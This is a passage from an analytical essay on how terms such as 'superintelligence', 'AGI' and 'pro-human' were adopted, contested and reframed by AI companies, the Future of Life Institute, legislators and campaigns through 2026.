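But the companies had help in reviving the word "superintelligence". In March 2025, three months before Meta set up its laboratory, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of a data company, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called the term AGI "not very useful" because AI might automate much of the economy before it could fold clothes, so there would be no clear finish line. They preferred "superintelligence", meaning systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". Wang went on to run Meta's laboratory, but nobody has documented whether he had a role in naming it.

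Companies were also unable to retire the term AGI. In the summer of 2025 Altman called it not very useful, and Fortune (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the White House adviser David Sacks both called AGI "overhyped". People kept using the term, which suggests that powerful people cannot make a term too embarrassing to use.

The term "AGI" remained in use after FLI published the Statement. The next day, 23 October, Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) described AGI as a "rallying cry" for leading laboratories. The following March, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published a framework for measuring progress towards AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". The Motley Fool called its count of company filings the "AGI Disclosure Index", although three of the five terms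 it searched for were forms of "superintelligence".

Other company terms hardly spread. Amazon had plenty of money and press attention, but "useful general intelligence" seems to have remained Amazon's own phrase. Anthropic could not even control which words people applied to it. In early 2025, Aguirre, of FLI, included Anthropic in his list of companies that had said they intended to develop AGI or superintelligence, while noting that Amodei disliked the term AGI.

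Money and coverage can therefore make a word more popular, at least when it is already familiar and attached to something large, but they are not enough to establish a new phrase or remove an old one.

### Turning a company's word against it

Before 2025, critics helped make "superintelligence" a politically risky word for officials to use. In September 2023, O'Shaughnessy (2023), who worked on technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that belief in a "sci-fi-esque" superintelligence had long existed in "corners of Silicon Valley". A minister who read this would not have wanted to use the word in a speech. The companies later adopted it anyway, because they were speaking to researchers and investors, who were less likely to be put off.

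FLI, by contrast, took the companies' ambition seriously and examined its implications. In December 2025, six weeks after the Statement, it released a safety index that gave eight companies only Ds and Fs for "existential safety". Kulp (2025) reported the grades and noted that many of these companies were "explicitly chasing superintelligence". The low grades would have been easier to dismiss if the companies had not stated that goal, since a company that makes only chatbots needs no plan for surviving a superintelligence.

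It is unclear whether this hurt companies that used the word. They kept using it in 2026, and the number mentioning AGI or superintelligence in filings kept growing. Of the companies The Motley Fool found mentioning either term, fourteen described it as an opportunity and six as a risk. FLI gave "superintelligence" a second public meaning, as something to prohibit, but did not displace its first meaning as a company goal.

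Its clearest success came from a document whose title does not mention superintelligence.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 FLI announced a declaration by churches, trade unions, conservative commentators and progressive groups. They had drafted it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in January. Its 33 principles cover many subjects that the Statement did not, including monopolies, personal data, chatbots that manipulate children, labels for AI-generated content, legal personhood for AI and criminal penalties for executives.

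*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) still names superintelligence in its third principle, "No Superintelligence Race", which repeats the Statement's demand almost word for word, with two small changes. The Statement requires broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will" be done safely and controllably, while the declaration requires consensus that it "can" be. A scientist might well agree that something can be done safely while doubting that a particular company will do it. The Statement also says only that the ban should not end before its conditions are met, while the declaration says "until", which suggests that the ban should end once they are.

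FLI kept superintelligence out of the more visible messaging. The declaration's preamble, which FLI signed, warns of a "race to replace" people as creators, carers, companions and workers. In the press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) describes the declaration without using the word "superintelligence". He writes of a "pro-human movement" and highlights bans on AI personhood and rules for labelling bots. FLI also launched an advertising campaign in five states called "Protect What's Human", with a budget of up to $8 million.

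This matches the prediction from the framing account. The demand hardly changed, while the public message moved from a future machine to children, jobs and families. FLI may have thought that more people would care about those. Hardin reports that 83% of Americans agreed with the most popular principle, that humanity must stay in control of AI. In a survey of 1,004 likely voters described on the declaration's website, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe. That is still a large majority, so FLI had no need to hide the demand, but it had a reason to put other concerns first.

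Aguirre was already publishing under the title *Keep the Future Human* in early 2025, months before the Statement, so FLI did not turn to "pro-human" because "superintelligence" had failed. FLI used "superintelligence" when it wanted to quote the companies and "human" when it wanted a broad coalition.

The label "pro-human" is also hard to oppose, because few people want to be called anti-human. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said in the press release that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in a "transhumanist project" to replace people and their families. The association with transhumanism, which had once made superintelligence sound eccentric to officials, now helped make it sound threatening to religious conservatives.

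At least one person who did not sign the Statement has signed the declaration, which uses the new vocabulary. The declaration's website lists Microsoft's Suleyman as a signatory, along with Bengio, Bannon, Rice, 904 others and 313 organisations. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to it.

The commitment is weaker than it sounds, because Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says only that signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. Suleyman could argue that what he calls Microsoft's "humanist" superintelligence already respects that spirit. The similarity between "humanist" and "pro-human" must also have made it easier for him to sign. FLI got the head of a superintelligence team to endorse a version of its demand by surrounding it with language he already used.

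It is unclear how far "pro-human" has spread beyond the campaign, since nobody seems to have counted that either. The headline of Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) used "human control" instead, as did the declaration that 22 countries made that September. The countries didn't necessarily take the phrase from FLI, since diplomats had argued about "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons for about a decade.

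### What governments can fix

Governments control the names of their own institutions. When Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, everyone had to use the new names. The renaming did not change how other people spoke. FLI still called its report cards the AI Safety Index in 2026, and companies still had safety teams.

"Frontier AI" seems to be the strongest example of government influence over the vocabulary of AI, though officials took the term from researchers and companies and did not decide its original meaning. Britain gave it prestige and helped it spread through a taskforce, a summit and a definition that other countries could accept.

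Legislators also borrow their terms from others. At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, five days before Zuckerberg's memo about Meta's new laboratory, Representative Jill Tokuda told a witness his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Her colleague Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and said its rogue machines were a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that at least matches human capabilities and can act without human intervention, according to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025). He was also working on an "AGI Safety Act".

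Members of Congress were therefore using both terms four months before the Statement, with help from a witness and a Hollywood film. The hearing also shows that associations with science fiction no longer kept everyone from using the terms, since Krishnamoorthi used the film to make AGI easier to understand.

Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence in his memo or his public letter, but Meta's 2026 annual report to the SEC defines it as AI that surpasses human intelligence. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in these reports, which probably gave Meta's lawyers a reason to be more explicit than he was. The definition is still loose, because it doesn't specify whose intelligence the AI must surpass, by how much, or at how many tasks.

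A definition in a statute would bind more people, but Congress had not passed one for superintelligence by December 2026. In one week of September 2026, President Trump used the word for all AI, and Sanders and Casar introduced a bill that used it for systems they thought nobody should build. If the bill became law, its definition would determine what prosecutors had to prove, but Trump and Meta could still use the word to mean something else.

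Some campaigners would prefer laws to avoid such words. Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that even "AI" covers too many systems, since a chatbot that talks to children and an algorithm that sets prices do different kinds of harm and need different rules. Many of the declaration's principles follow this approach, which lets a legislator write a rule about chatbots and suicidal users without deciding what intelligence is. It works less well for superintelligence, because nobody can yet describe the system or list everything it might do.

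### Words that nobody controls

Many terms had respectable sponsors and still did not catch on. Ian Hogarth's taskforce did not adopt his phrase "God-like AI". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* considers "TAI", short for transformative AI, alongside "frontier AI" and "superintelligence". Specialists knew the term TAI, but no leading company or government seems to have named an AI laboratory or institute after it. These examples don't include usage counts, so they are weak evidence of how often people use the terms, but they show that an influential sponsor is not enough to make a term catch on.

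*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a study of news language, notes that people now call even simple, single-purpose algorithms "AI". The media have therefore used "AGI" to distinguish futuristic machines from everyday ones. When people apply "AGI" to products already on sale, as Huang did, they need another word for what comes next. This shift would probably happen even if no company encouraged it, though a company can take advantage of it.

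People can keep a meaning fairly stable within a text they control. OpenAI and Microsoft fixed the meaning of AGI in a contract for several years, and FLI carried its demand from one document to another with only small changes. But people lose that control when others paraphrase the text, even others who agree with them.

In 2026, the Team Human campaign linked to the Statement and described it as a call for "no smarter-than-human AI" until scientists and the public agree. The Statement's threshold is much higher, so a machine slightly more intelligent than most people would break the rule Team Human describes but not the one FLI's signatories asked for. The campaign also uses "frontier AI" and "superintelligence" on the same page as "smarter-than-human AI". Team Human's *#TeamHuman* lists as supporters online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined, and the Center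 for AI Safety was to deliver the campaign's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.
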